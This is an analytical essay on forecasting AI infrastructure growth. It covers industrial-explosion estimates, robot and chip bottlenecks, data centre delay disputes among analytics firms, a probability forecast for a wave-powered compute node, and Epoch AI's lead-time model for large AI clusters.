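In the second stage, robots replace the human workers. One of Davidson and Hadshar's two estimates of how quickly the number of robots could double is based on American manufacturers, which own physical capital worth about twice the value they add each year. Capital of this kind could therefore reproduce itself in roughly two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI direction could make it two to four times as productive, which would cut the doubling time to a year or less.

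Their other estimate starts with a $100,000 humanoid robot that works day and night and does $240,000 worth of labour a year, so it pays for itself in five months. But doubling the number of robots in five months would mean building new factories in weeks, which would be very expensive, if possible at all. Allowing for this and for cheaper labour, they again estimate a doubling time of about a year. Elsewhere in the note they say "a few years". The world's stock of robots last took six years to double.

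The third stage is nanotechnology, in which machines far too small to see build things atom by atom. Smaller things can reproduce faster. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so Davidson and Hadshar take days or weeks as the fastest possible doubling time. Animal populations show that such growth is physically possible, but not that anyone can build machines that reproduce as quickly and also make turbines.

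### How the input-output calculation works

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) supports the second stage with government data. Binder, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Coefficient Giving, calculates that a fully automated economy using 2017 American production methods could double its output about once a year.

A one-product economy shows the principle. Suppose machines worth $100 make $80 worth of new machines a year, and $10 of that replaces machines that have worn out. If the owners put all the rest to work, the stock grows at 70% a year. With continuous reinvestment it doubles in

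$$\frac{\ln 2}{0.7} \approx 1 \text{ year.}$$

A real economy makes many products, and each industry needs the others. Input-output tables record how much every industry buys from every other one, such as the electricity and ore that go into a tonne of aluminium. Binder uses tables for 402 industries, along with records of the buildings and equipment each industry owns. If x lists the output of every industry, the balance is

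$$x = Ax + Dx + gKx$$

Ax is the materials and services that industries use up, Dx is what replaces worn-out capital, and gKx is the new capital needed to grow at a rate g. The calculation finds the highest g at which every industry gets what it needs, along with the mix of industries that allows it. That mix has far more steelworks and machine shops than today's economy and far fewer restaurants.

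Binder replaces human labour in the tables with robots and computer chips, which the economy then also has to make. They are a small part of the total, so a tenfold increase in their cost hardly changes the result. A $30,000 robot that replaces round-the-clock labour costing $30 an hour pays for itself in six weeks.

The high growth rate comes mainly from reinvestment. People now consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. More factories would be little use without workers to run them, but robots could do that work. Even an economy that reinvested only half its output would then double every 20 months.

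Lead times slow this growth without stopping it. In the one-product economy, ignoring wear, suppose new machines take a time L to come into use. If the growth rate would be r without the delay, it becomes the g that satisfies

$$g = r\,e^{-gL}$$

If an economy would double every year without construction delays, a six-month delay raises its doubling time to 1.3 years, a two-year delay to 2 years, and a four-year delay to 2.7 years. Binder's own result with construction delays is still a doubling time well under two years.

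The calculation assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work people do and can control robots as well as people control their bodies. It assumes no new technology, so the result is too low if AI also invents better methods. It also assumes that the economy already has the right mix of industries, so the yearly doubling is a poor guide to the first few years.

Binder models the transition years separately. In this model, total production would take several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first. A company trying to build a data centre during that boom might face longer queues than it would now.

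### Objections from chips, factories and robot joints

Binder argues that if one task in 20 still needs people, production could grow twentyfold before it needed more workers, because the workers whose tasks were automated could move to the remaining one. This is Amdahl's law with p, the automated share of tasks, at 95%. The argument holds for tasks that many people can learn, but it is weaker for a safety inspection that only a few licensed engineers may carry out.

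Binder expects slow adoption to delay the explosion by a few years, and expects regulation to fail because some country would always allow the robots. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), accepted that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but thought it gave very little information about how likely one is. That is fair, because the tables measure what the factories could do, not what governments would permit.

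The robots need chips, and chip factories are among the slowest things to build. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* describes a loop in which robots build chip factories, the chips run better AI, and the AI designs better robots. It gives time lags in such loops as one reason not to expect a very sudden change.

Binder, posting as djbinder, replied to this concern in an online discussion. He said that chips are only a small part of the capital such an economy needs, so it could compensate for their long lead times by building more capacity. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the economy doubles every year, it has to start eight times as much chip capacity each year as it opens. This is feasible if chip factories are a small enough share of everything it builds. Binder added that he hadn't studied chips in detail, and that a bottleneck could be hidden inside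 a broader industry in his data. He also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computation as a human brain.

Binder and the Samsung engineer disagree less than it seems from their numbers. The engineer is estimating how fast today's chip industry could grow over the next two to three years, while Binder is estimating how fast an economy could grow once its industries had reorganised for growth. The engineer's estimate is more useful to someone who needs chips in 2028, because most of the factories that will make them are already under construction.

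Robots have their own supply chain. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, estimate that the world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gear units that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into the slow, strong movement of a joint. Their typical humanoid needs six reducers of the planetary type and four of the cycloidal type. The world makes about 3 million and 2 million of these a year, so either one would limit production to

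$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{6} = \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{4} = 500{,}000 \text{ humanoids a year.}$$

Even this estimate assumes that no other industry gets any reducers. A robot with more dexterous hands would also need more joints. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if most manufacturers copied it, the number of reducers per robot could triple.

Reducers, however, are much easier to make than chips, because their tolerances are measured in micrometres and their factories need no clean rooms. Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold by 2030, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Robots with simple grippers would also be good enough for much warehouse and factory work.

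The robot factories take time to build too. Denain and Rivière expect that, with unlimited money, a new one would take six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant in those Western countries would be quicker, taking six to ten months. New industries also took time to build in past emergencies. American synthetic rubber production grew more than fourfold a year during the Second World War, but the industry still took four years to build from almost nothing.

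Denain and Rivière then suppose that very capable robots create a surge in demand at the end of 2027. They estimate production three years later:

| Humanoids a year by the end of 2030 | Their judgement |
|---|---|
| 1.5–3 million | clearly achievable |
| 5–10 million | plausible if reducer output grows quickly and factories open on time |
| more than 15 million | only if things go unusually well |

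Binder expects tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI, which is at or above the top of this range. But Denain and Rivière assume that human engineers run the expansion, and they don't account for robots helping to build more robots. Both choices would matter more as the number of robots grew.

A limit of 500,000 humanoids a year would slow an industrial explosion much more than it would slow AI hardware projects. Denain and Rivière estimate that about 40,000 construction workers could build all the factories needed to make 10 million humanoids a year. A few hundred thousand capable robots would greatly enlarge the workforce that builds data centres, if their owners used them for that.

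### What AI could shorten in a node at sea

Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) proposes estimating development times one technology at a time, because a builder can't predict from an economy-wide growth rate when a particular machine will work. Researchers would define a technology precisely, state what they assume about AI, and estimate how long that AI would need to develop it. They could then change the assumptions to see how much the estimate changes.

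Epoch AI concedes that this kind of forecasting sometimes fails. Konstantin Tsiolkovsky worked out in 1903 that liquid fuel could carry a rocket into space, 41 years before one got there, but Epoch AI chose that example because the prediction came true. He also showed only that space travel was possible, and didn't predict when it would happen.

The method is useful even without a model of superintelligence. If many AI systems as good as human experts could develop a machine in two years, smarter ones could presumably do it at least as fast. But if the expert-level systems couldn't do it in two years, smarter ones still might, by finding a route that human experts missed.

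The method suits a node at sea. In this example, the technology is a drifting node that makes 200 kW from waves, runs about 130 GPUs, and has a design that has survived a two-year sea trial. Its builder already has a smaller prototype. The available AI systems match the best human engineers and work ten times as fast, but have only today's shipyards, crews and robots. The durations below are invented for illustration, and the chips arrive while the yard is building the hull.

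| Step | Without AI | With AI | What sets the remaining time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design and simulation | 9 months | 1 month | choices that people make, and checks |
| Building the hull | 6 months | 5 months | rolling, welding and coating steel |
| Fitting out and commissioning | 3 months | 2 months | installation and tests under load |
| Weather window and tow | 1 month | 1 month | the sea |
| Sea trial | 24 months | 24 months | wear, corrosion and storms |
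| Finding faults and correcting the drawings | 5 months | 1 month | inspection of the recovered parts |
| **Total** | **48 months** | **34 months** | |

AI saves 14 months, 12 of them in design and fault-finding. Robots working day and night might cut the hull work from five months to two, which would bring the whole project down to 31 months. The trial would then take up more than three-quarters of the schedule.

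Choosing the launch date well can shorten the wait for a severe storm a little. A node launched in April may not meet one until autumn. A September launch brings the node into winter weather sooner but leaves fewer calm days for the tow. AI can weigh these risks better than a tired project manager, but it can't make winter storms arrive earlier.

Having to build a new hull and repeat the trial would delay even the AI-assisted builder by 32 months. Good simulation could save the most time here, by finding the fault before anyone cuts the steel.

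When design is cheap, a company can also test several versions at once. If each version had an independent 50% chance of surviving the trial, testing four would give a 94% chance that at least one survived. The company would have to pay for four hulls, though, and the chance would be lower if the versions shared parts, because they could fail together.

Starting series production eight months into the trial, with one winter of data, would bring it forward by 16 months, slightly more than the total time AI saves in the table. AI could make this less risky by spotting early signs of wear in the sensor readings, but it would miss a bearing that fails without warning in month 20.

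## Estimating when an announced project will run

When a company announces a project, it usually gives the date the project will start running if everything goes to plan. A forecast should instead give the probability that the project will be running by that date, and by a few later dates.

A forecaster first has to decide what counts as running. In early November 2026, Core Scientific was billing CoreWeave for 485 MW of the 590 MW in their contracts and commissioning the rest, according to NewsBreak's *Core Scientific Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). The work was 82% complete by billed capacity, but a forecaster who treated the contracts as a single project would have counted it as unfinished.

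### Discounting by stage

Announcing a project costs very little, so developers announce far more than they can build. By April 2026, the Texas grid operator was assessing requests for more than 410 GW from large customers, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues classify 311 GW of data centre demand there as "phantom". Developers often announce several projects at once to see which gets permits and power first (Latitude Media, 2026), and may never intend to build them all.

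The same thing is happening with gas power. Axios' *A stunning U.S. gas build-out is coming — maybe* (2026) reports that the gas capacity planned for American data centre sites roughly doubled in six months, to 189 GW. GE Vernova would need more than six years to produce that much capacity at the rate it hopes to reach by 2030.

The stage a project has reached is a better guide to when it will run than its announced date. Knuhtsen and colleagues say a project begins to leave the riskiest phase once it has at least two, and preferably all three, of land, a defined power source and approved permits. Ordering equipment with long lead times is another good sign, because it requires a deposit. After that, satellite images can show foundations, a roof and eventually chillers.

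Many announcements fail this test. In June 2025, APR Energy announced a campus of up to 400 MW in Texas, with a first phase due in early 2026, while it was still looking for a developer and customers. A company's own description of its progress can also mislead. Fermi America said on its website that the initial phase of construction was complete, but Cleanview's *The World's Largest Planned Data Center Is Running Into Trouble* (2026) found from satellite images that work on the first buildings hadn't begun.

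Once the stage is known, the forecast has two parts:

$$P(\text{running by a date}) = P(\text{finishes at all}) \times P(\text{slip is short enough, if it finishes})$$

The slip is the time by which a project misses its announced date. The shares below are invented to show the method:

| Stage today | Finish at all | Finishers on time | Finishers less than a year late or on time | Running on the announced date | Running within a year of it |
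|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced | 30% | 10% | 30% | 3% | 9% |
| Permitted | 60% | 25% | 55% | 15% | 33% |
| Equipment ordered | 80% | 40% | 75% | 32% | 60% |
| Under construction | 95% | 60% | 90% | 57% | 86% |
| Commissioning | 99% | 80% | 98% | 79% | 97% |

With these numbers, allowing an extra year adds six percentage points to the chance that a project will be running if it exists only on paper, because most such projects never finish. It adds 28 points if the project's equipment is on order.

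Real shares for each stage are hard to find because the firms that collect them sell them. Sightline Climate (2026), an energy and infrastructure data firm, scores projects on a "Readiness Curve" but gives the scores only to clients. Others have to work out the shares from published totals.

### Reference-class forecasting

Reference-class forecasting starts from the outcomes of similar projects instead of the details of the plan. It corrects what the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to go better than most others like it. In an experiment that Buehler, Griffin and Ross published in 1994, students expected to finish their theses in 34 days on average and took 56. Only about 30% finished by their predicted date.

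The forecaster chooses a class of finished projects, lists how far each one missed its plan, and adds enough to the new plan to cover the overruns in the desired share of those projects. In 2004 the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI did this for Britain's Department for Transport. They advised adding 40% to a rail project's estimated cost for a 50% chance of staying within the resulting budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

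Overruns differ enormously between types of project. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) gives these averages:

| Type of project | Average cost overrun |
|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% |
| Electricity transmission | 8% |
| Wind power | 13% |
| Fossil-fuel power plants | 16% |
| Buildings | 62% |
| Information technology | 73% |
| Hydroelectric dams | 75% |
| Nuclear power | 120% |

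Flyvbjerg and Gardner think solar and wind projects do well because they consist of many identical factory-made units, so builders learn from each one. A large fleet of nodes at sea could have the same advantage, but the first node can't.

These are cost overruns, and a type of project that stays on budget can still be late. *Nearly 60 gigawatts of U.S. clean power stalled, trade group finds* (Chediak, 2026) reports an average delay of 19 months for 59 GW of American clean energy projects. The trade group, which has an interest in criticising government policy, blames grid connections, supply constraints and regulation. Even so, a solar farm that is cheap to build can clearly wait a long time for a connection.

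Data centres have their own reference classes. The property firm JLL puts the global average time to build a 50 MW data centre at 18 months, according to NewsBreak's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). IREN, a company that rents out AI computers, told investors on that call that it had taken about 14 months, including the computing cluster. Cleanview reports that the first 200 MW at Abilene took 15 months from the start of construction. DataOne's plan to deliver 50 MW in four months should have looked doubtful. It took 10 to 11 months, which was still faster than any of these.

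Companies tend to quote their fastest builds, so a reference class built from their examples will be too optimistic. A narrower class can help if it matches the project better. For example, delays seem to be most pronounced among smaller and newer developers, so an average that includes Google would underestimate a newcomer's delay. But a very narrow class may contain only two or three projects.

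### Why small risks add up

Suppose a data centre needs its permits, its transformer and its chips by a certain day. Each has an 80% chance of being ready, and the three are independent. The chance that all of them are ready is

$$0.8 \times 0.8 \times 0.8 \approx 51\%.$$

If a project depends on three items that each have an 80% chance of being on time, and their delays are independent, the project has only about a 50% chance of being on time. A manager who checks each item separately could miss this, because each one is likely to be on time. With ten requirements at 95% each, the project's chance is about 60%.

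Independence is often a poor assumption, because one supplier or one regulator can hold up several things at once. Suppose there is a 15% chance that a supplier runs late and delays all three requirements together. Each requirement still has an 80% chance overall, so without that shared delay each one has a 94% chance:

| What causes the delays | All three on time | All three late |
|---|---|---|
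| Three separate causes | 51% | 0.8% |
| Mostly one late supplier | 71% | 15% |
| Only one late supplier | 80% | 20% |

When deliveries share a cause of delay, their delays tend to happen together. This makes it more likely that everything arrives on time, and far more likely that everything is late. It also means that delays no longer average out across many projects.

If the 80% figures apply only if the supplier delivers on time, late delivery is an extra risk, and the chance of finishing on time falls to 0.85 × 51%, or about 44%. Forecasters therefore need to know which risks each estimate already includes.

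Politics can be a shared cause too. The analytics firm Orennia estimated that the November 2026 midterm elections had put 191 GW of planned American data centres at new risk, mostly in Texas, Ohio and Georgia (Wilden, 2026, *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments*). Core Scientific told investors that it expected no effect on its own deliveries. Both could be right, since new rules usually harm projects without permits more than buildings that are nearly finished.

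### How many data centres would be late in 2026?

Between February and June 2026, three firms that sell data published apparently contradictory accounts of how many data centres due that year would be delayed. Sightline Climate predicted that 30–50% of the capacity due in 2026 would be delayed past the end of the year. SynMax, which analyses satellite images, found about 40% of projects at risk of delay, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* (2026). SemiAnalysis replied that its own forecasts had barely changed.

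| | Sightline Climate | SynMax | SemiAnalysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published finding | 30–50% late | about 40% at risk | forecasts changed by about 1% for hyperscalers' own sites and under 5% for leased ones |
| Share of what | capacity announced for 2026 worldwide | projects due in 2026, with American examples | its own earlier forecast for North America |
| Meaning of "late" | not open by 31 December | more than three months behind | not measured |
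| Main method | project announcements, permits and construction data | satellite images checked against permits and interviews | local filings, satellite images and site visits |

SemiAnalysis's percentages measure how much it revised its forecast over six months, not how many projects missed their announced dates. Suppose developers announce 10 GW for 2026, and an analyst forecasts from the start that only 6 GW will open that year. If 6 GW opens, 40% of the announced capacity is late, but the analyst has revised nothing. A forecast can also stay the same because it is consistently wrong, or because a delay at one site offsets good news at another.

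Knuhtsen and colleagues make a good case against using Sightline's list as the denominator. They say that it consists largely of big public announcements, many of which never had a realistic date. They also criticise unnamed public estimates that put Cloudburst, a campus in San Marcos, Texas, at 1.2 GW in 2026. Cloudburst had promised only 50 MW for that year. If an estimate counts the other 1,150 MW as late, most of the delay it reports is in capacity that was not due in 2026.

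*Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) gives Sightline's figures in more detail. The firm was tracking 777 large data centres announced since 2024. About 140 of them, with a total capacity of at least 16 GW, were due in 2026. About 5 GW of that capacity was under construction, and the other 11 GW had only been announced. Sightline says that 26% of the capacity expected in 2025 was late, though Latitude Media and Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays* (2026) apply roughly the same share to 110 projects. A share of capacity and a share of projects can differ a lot when some projects are twenty times the size of others.

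Sightline's prediction is surprisingly optimistic given its own data. If 30–50% of the 16 GW is late, 8–11 GW will open on time. Even if all 5 GW under construction finished on schedule, another 3–6 GW would have to come from sites with no visible work in February. Builders would have ten months to finish those sites, which usually takes 12 to 18 months. Either the prediction was too optimistic or Sightline had missed some construction.

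SemiAnalysis believes the construction count is far too low. It says two hyperscalers alone were building more than 5 GW for themselves. This is a strong objection only if that capacity was due in 2026. SemiAnalysis doesn't specify whether it was, and a campus under construction now can open as late as 2028.

Other counts show how much depends on definitions:

- CBRE, a property company, counted 5.99 GW under construction in the United States at the end of 2025, according to Business Report's *Is America’s data center boom slowing down?*.
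- MSCI's *The data center boom* (2025) gives more than 47 GW worldwide that December.
- JLL counted over 66 GW in North America in mid-2026, according to CRE Daily's *Data Center Demand Doubles as Frontier Markets Surge* (2026).

Construction can't have grown elevenfold in half a year. Some counts probably leave out sites that companies build for themselves. JLL's *Data center demand exceeds expectations as H1 2026 absorption hits record* (2026) reports 28 GW of these. Some may also include a whole campus as soon as work starts on its first building.

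The same problem affects SynMax's figure. Its images from early April showed six cleared plots at a ten-building campus in Shackelford County, Texas, with signs of building work on only one. SynMax thought one building might be ready by the end of 2026 but considered 2027 more realistic. Oracle and OpenAI said the work was on schedule. A company can call a campus on time because the first building is on schedule, while an analyst who expects all ten buildings by the same date calls it late.

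News reports then made the numbers sound worse. Knuhtsen and colleagues trace the claim that half of America's data centres faced delay or cancellation to a Bloomberg article that used Sightline's data. Some outlets shortened this to "cancelled", although Sightline had found only nine cancelled projects. In July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed the 30–50% estimate to a firm called Currence. The article's figures for projects, total capacity and construction match Sightline's from February, so it adds no independent support for the estimate.

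All three firms have something to gain from the dispute. Sightline reused its estimate in the first edition of a new newsletter, and its clients include utilities. SemiAnalysis repeatedly refers readers to its paid model and says it "successfully predicted" that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power at the end of 2026. But it wrote this in June, so it could only show that its forecast matched CoreWeave's own.

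### What had opened by late 2026

Too few outcomes had been reported by early December to settle the dispute. Core Scientific had most of its CoreWeave capacity in service, though well after its original dates. IREN moved more than $4 billion of expected annual recurring revenue from 2026 to January or February 2027, according to UA.News' *IREN delays over $4bn in annual recurring revenue until January* (2026). The company blamed delivery times and a change its customer had requested. Sightline would count IREN's project as late because the delay crosses the end of the year, but a slip of a month or two wouldn't meet SynMax's definition.

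JLL reports that companies in North America took up a record 25 GW of data centre space in the first half of 2026. This figure reflects demand more than openings, because tenants are now signing contracts for space due in 2028. JLL also reports that developers in Austin and San Antonio completed 1.7 GW in those six months, which is better evidence of construction speed.

Even a year with many delays could set a record. Axios reports that nearly 6 GW opened in 2025, by Sightline's count. If half of the 16 GW due in 2026 is late, the other 8 GW would still be a third more than in 2025.

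Judging the predictions fairly would require each firm's list of projects at the time, with the promised capacity and date of each. Sightline's estimate is more useful for announcements as a whole, and SemiAnalysis's approach is better for projects that already have land, power and permits. SemiAnalysis is more pessimistic than Sightline about projects that are still only plans, since it generally expects them in 2028 or later.

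### A forecast for a commercial node at sea

The same method can estimate the chance that a wave-powered node with a stated output of about 200 kW will be in paid service by 31 December 2027, meaning that it is floating at its working site and selling computing to customers. In practice the question is about Panthalassa's Ocean 4, because Mocean doesn't expect commercial deployments before 2030 and HiCloud's seabed data centre gets its power through a cable.

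Ocean 4 is at an early stage. Panthalassa has a factory and plenty of money, but as of early December 2026 it hadn't launched the smaller Ocean 3. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded, so readers can multiply the probabilities even though the risks are related.

| Input | Value | Evidence or assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Ocean 3's status | final checks in early December 2026 | evidence |
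| Ocean 3's slip | about four months behind the chief executive's date | evidence |
| Time from Ocean-2's first trial to Ocean 3's final checks | 34 months | evidence |
| Planned date for Ocean 4 | 2027 | evidence of the company's plan |
| Ocean 3 works well enough by summer 2027 to go ahead with Ocean 4 | 65% | assumption |
| The factory finishes Ocean 4 by October | 35% | assumption |
| Ocean 4 reaches its site and passes commissioning by mid-December | 60% | assumption |
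| It has paying customers by 31 December | 80% | assumption |
| **All four steps succeed** | **11%** | calculated from the assumptions |

The factory step has the lowest probability because Ocean 4 needs almost seven times the power of Ocean 3 and Panthalassa has only about a year. If the next model takes another 34 months, it will launch around October 2029. The company could save time by cutting steel before it has Ocean 3's results, but that would increase the risk of a fault during commissioning. The last step is the easiest because the company plans to sell on spot markets.

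The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Someone more sceptical might choose 50%, 20%, 45% and 70%, which gives 3%. An optimist who chose 85%, 60%, 80% and 90% would get 37%, which still makes Panthalassa more likely to miss the date than meet it.

Wave energy's record is another reason for caution. Révolution Énergétique's *Cette startup veut créer des data center alimentés par l’énergie des vagues* states that no serious commercial wave-power project has ever entered service. This is slightly overstated, because a small plant built into a breakwater at Mutriku, in Spain, has supplied the grid since 2011. But a fixed plant on the shore is a poor comparison for a vessel in the open Pacific, and closer ones, such as Pelamis, failed.

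A reasonable estimate for the end of 2027 is therefore about 10%. Estimates of 30% by the end of 2028 and 50% by the end of 2030 seem plausible, but they are judgements rather than calculations. A successful winter at sea for Ocean 3 would justify raising all three estimates. If workers haven't started welding Ocean 4's hull by September 2027, the chance for that year will be close to zero.

### From one node to a gigawatt

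A gigawatt is 5,000 times the stated output of one Ocean 4. The number of times the fleet would have to double is

$$\log_2 \frac{1{,}000{,}000\ \text{kW}}{200\ \text{kW}} = \log_2 5{,}000 \approx 12.3.$$

The table assumes that the first node enters service at the end of 2027, which is unlikely, and that every node always delivers its full 200 kW. The doubling times are assumptions too.

| Fleet doubles every | Time from one node to 1 GW | Date reached | Nodes added per week in the last doubling |
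|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 6.1 years | early 2034 | 96 |
| 1 year | 12.3 years | spring 2040 | 48 |
| 2 years | 24.6 years | mid-2052 | 24 |

Other industries have grown at roughly the two faster rates. American synthetic rubber production doubled in under six months during the Second World War, and TSMC's packaging capacity has doubled about once a year since 2024. The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double, which is slower than any rate in the table. The rubber producers and TSMC already had waiting customers and a working product, while Panthalassa has not yet shown that it has either.

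The first few doublings could go quickly. If Panthalassa launched 16 nodes together, it would skip four doublings and need only 8.3 more. The last doublings are much harder, because in the final one the fleet has to grow from 2,500 nodes to 5,000. Even at the slowest rate in the table, Panthalassa would have to finish 24 steel vessels a week, not counting replacements for any that wear out.

If the nodes averaged only half their stated output, the fleet would have to double once more to reach a gigawatt. Launching the first node two years late would make every date in the table two years later. Doubling every year instead of every six months would delay the gigawatt by about six years.

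## Physical limits in forecasts of total AI computing capacity

A forecast of the world's total AI computing capacity covers hundreds of projects, so one late site matters much less than a shortage that delays them all. By late 2025, manufacturers had delivered AI chips with the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. The chips alone would draw over 10 GW. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to account for networking, cooling and the rest of the building, giving a total of about 25 GW, compared with New York State's peak demand of around 31 GW.

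### Four ways to include a physical limit

The simplest forecast extends past growth. If capacity is C₀ today and multiplies by g every year, then after t years it is

$$C(t) = C_0 \times g^{t}$$

Epoch AI extrapolated past growth for single AI supercomputers. Their power needs and hardware costs had doubled every year, so if the trend continued, the largest one in 2030 would need 9 GW and cost hundreds of billions of dollars. Such a forecast reflects physical limits only if they have already slowed the growth in the data. It also depends on the period chosen. Epoch AI estimates that the computing capacity chipmakers add each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 but has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Extending the 2023 rate for two more years would have overestimated the quarterly additions by a factor of nearly six.

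A second method estimates how much computing each scarce input would allow and takes the smallest figure:

$$C = \min(C_{\text{chips}},\ C_{\text{power}},\ C_{\text{money}},\ \ldots)$$

Forecasters have to convert all the limits to the same unit, and the conversion rate changes over time. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that the energy efficiency of AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year, so each year's chips give a gigawatt of new sites about 40% more computing capacity than the previous year's.

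Forecasters who base the power limit on announced projects also have to discount the announced power. In *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026), Uptime Institute expects developers to build half of the proposed data centres above 100 MW, and half of those to reach their planned power. It concludes that 25% of the planned power will be in active use. This figure leaves out power used by sites that open but fall short of their planned power. If those sites averaged half their planned power, the total would be 37.5%.

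Using the lowest limit as the forecast usually overestimates capacity when the limits are uncertain, as explained below. It can also underestimate capacity, because it ignores ways to get more from a scarce input. For example, an operator short of power can run chips a little more slowly, which usually gets more computing from each watt.

The third method allows for this. Economists often use the formula

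$$C = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}K^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}P^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where K and P are the supplies of chips and power relative to today's, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. They usually quote the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which is zero when neither can replace the other at all.

| Elasticity σ | Computing if power halves | Computing if chips increase a hundredfold |
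|---|---|---|
| 0 (the minimum) | 50% of today's | no change |
| 0.5 | 67% | 2 times today's |
| 1 | 71% | 10 times today's |

The choice of σ hardly matters for small changes but matters a lot for large ones. With σ at 1, a hundred times as many chips would do ten times as much computing without any extra power. No operator could do that with today's chips, since each chip would get only 1% of its normal power. Economic models can also leave out time, and Epoch AI criticises GATE, a model of AI investment, for this. In GATE, the optimal investment in AI today is $25 trillion, but the model doesn't explicitly represent construction steps that must happen in sequence.

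The fourth method adds that missing time. It finds the date when the trend would reach a given capacity and adds a delay, D, that grows with the capacity:

$$T(C) = T_{\text{trend}}(C) + D(C)$$

Its typical error is to include waiting that buyers can avoid by ordering early.

### Epoch AI's lead-time model

Epoch AI's 2025 essay on lead times is the best-known example of this method. It argues that AI companies meet slower suppliers as they spend more:

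| What the company has to do | Spending on computing | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent GPUs | under $30 million | about 0 |
| Buy GPUs | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Significantly upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

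These estimates are rough, and each is based on a few examples. The six-month estimate for buying GPUs comes partly from Meta, which took that long to add 10,000 GPUs to a research cluster. For upgrading a factory, Epoch AI starts with a wait of 12–18 months for ASML's machines and adds time to install them and ramp up production. For a new factory, it starts with the construction time at TSMC's Arizona site, about three years, and adds time for permits.

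Between the first row and the last, spending rises 10,000-fold, or four tenfold steps, and the lead time grows by four to five years. That gives the essay's rule that each tenfold increase in computing adds about a year to the lead time. OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing in 2025, and that amount was growing 2.2-fold a year. On that trend, it would own a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030. Allowing for longer lead times, Epoch AI expects one around 2035.

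The five-year delay looks too long at first. Going from $15 billion to $1 trillion takes only

$$\log_{10}\frac{1{,}000}{15} \approx 1.8$$

tenfold steps, so by the rule the last purchase should take 1.8 years longer than the first. Adding 1.8 years to 2030 gives 2032, not 2035.

The essay doesn't give its formula, but its argument explains the gap. Investors are unsure of the returns, so they buy some computing, wait to see what it earns, and only then buy more. Each round of investment therefore starts after the previous one has finished, and its extra delay pushes back all the later rounds. At 2.2-fold growth, a round takes a year on the original trend, and the trillion is 5.3 rounds away. The first round takes about two months longer than a year and the fifth about 18 months longer. On average, each round takes 0.9 years longer, half of the final 1.8:

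$$D \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times 1.8 \times 5.3 \approx 4.9 \text{ years}$$

Starting in the middle of 2025, this calculation comes close to both of Epoch AI's dates:

| Round | Value of computing at the end | Date on the trend | Date with growing lead times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $33 billion | mid-2026 | late 2026 |
| 2 | $73 billion | mid-2027 | early 2028 |
| 3 | $160 billion | mid-2028 | early 2030 |
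| 4 | $351 billion | mid-2029 | early 2032 |
| 5 | $773 billion | mid-2030 | late 2034 |
| First third of the sixth | $1 trillion | late 2030 | late 2035 |

The essay is inconsistent about the size of the effect. Its closing caveat is that lead times might grow by "4 months instead of 8 months" for each tenfold increase, but the rest of the essay uses a year. The same calculation would put the trillion-dollar cluster in early 2034 if the figure were eight months, and in mid-2032 if it were four.

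How long investors wait matters even more. If they place each order on the date the trend implies, without waiting for results, the trillion arrives 1.8 years late. If they foresee the longer lead times and order that much earlier, it arrives on time. Epoch AI acknowledges that its argument depends on investors waiting for deployment, and that some work, such as permitting, can start before the funding is in place.

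### How the model compares with 2026

One year of data isn't enough to test the model properly. In the calculation above, OpenAI's growth would slow from 2.2-fold a year to about 2.0-fold in the first year and 1.7-fold in the second. Outside estimates of a company's computing capacity aren't accurate enough to detect the first-year slowdown.

The record size of a single data centre is easier to track. Epoch AI measures it by IT power, the power available to the computers themselves, and finds that the record has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. These are some of the past and planned record-holders:

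| Date | Site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google, Papillion | 237 MW |
| June 2025 | Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| March 2026 | Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| October 2026 | Amazon and Anthropic, New Carlisle | 1,037 MW |
| February 2027, planned | Colossus 2 | 1,531 MW |
| January 2028, planned | Meta, Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
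| May 2028, planned | Microsoft, Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) confirms that New Carlisle had reached 1,037 MW by November, and says that about 80% of its estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If the 946 MW estimate for Colossus 2 were wrong by that much, the doubling time between August 2024 and June 2026 could be from 9 to 15 months.

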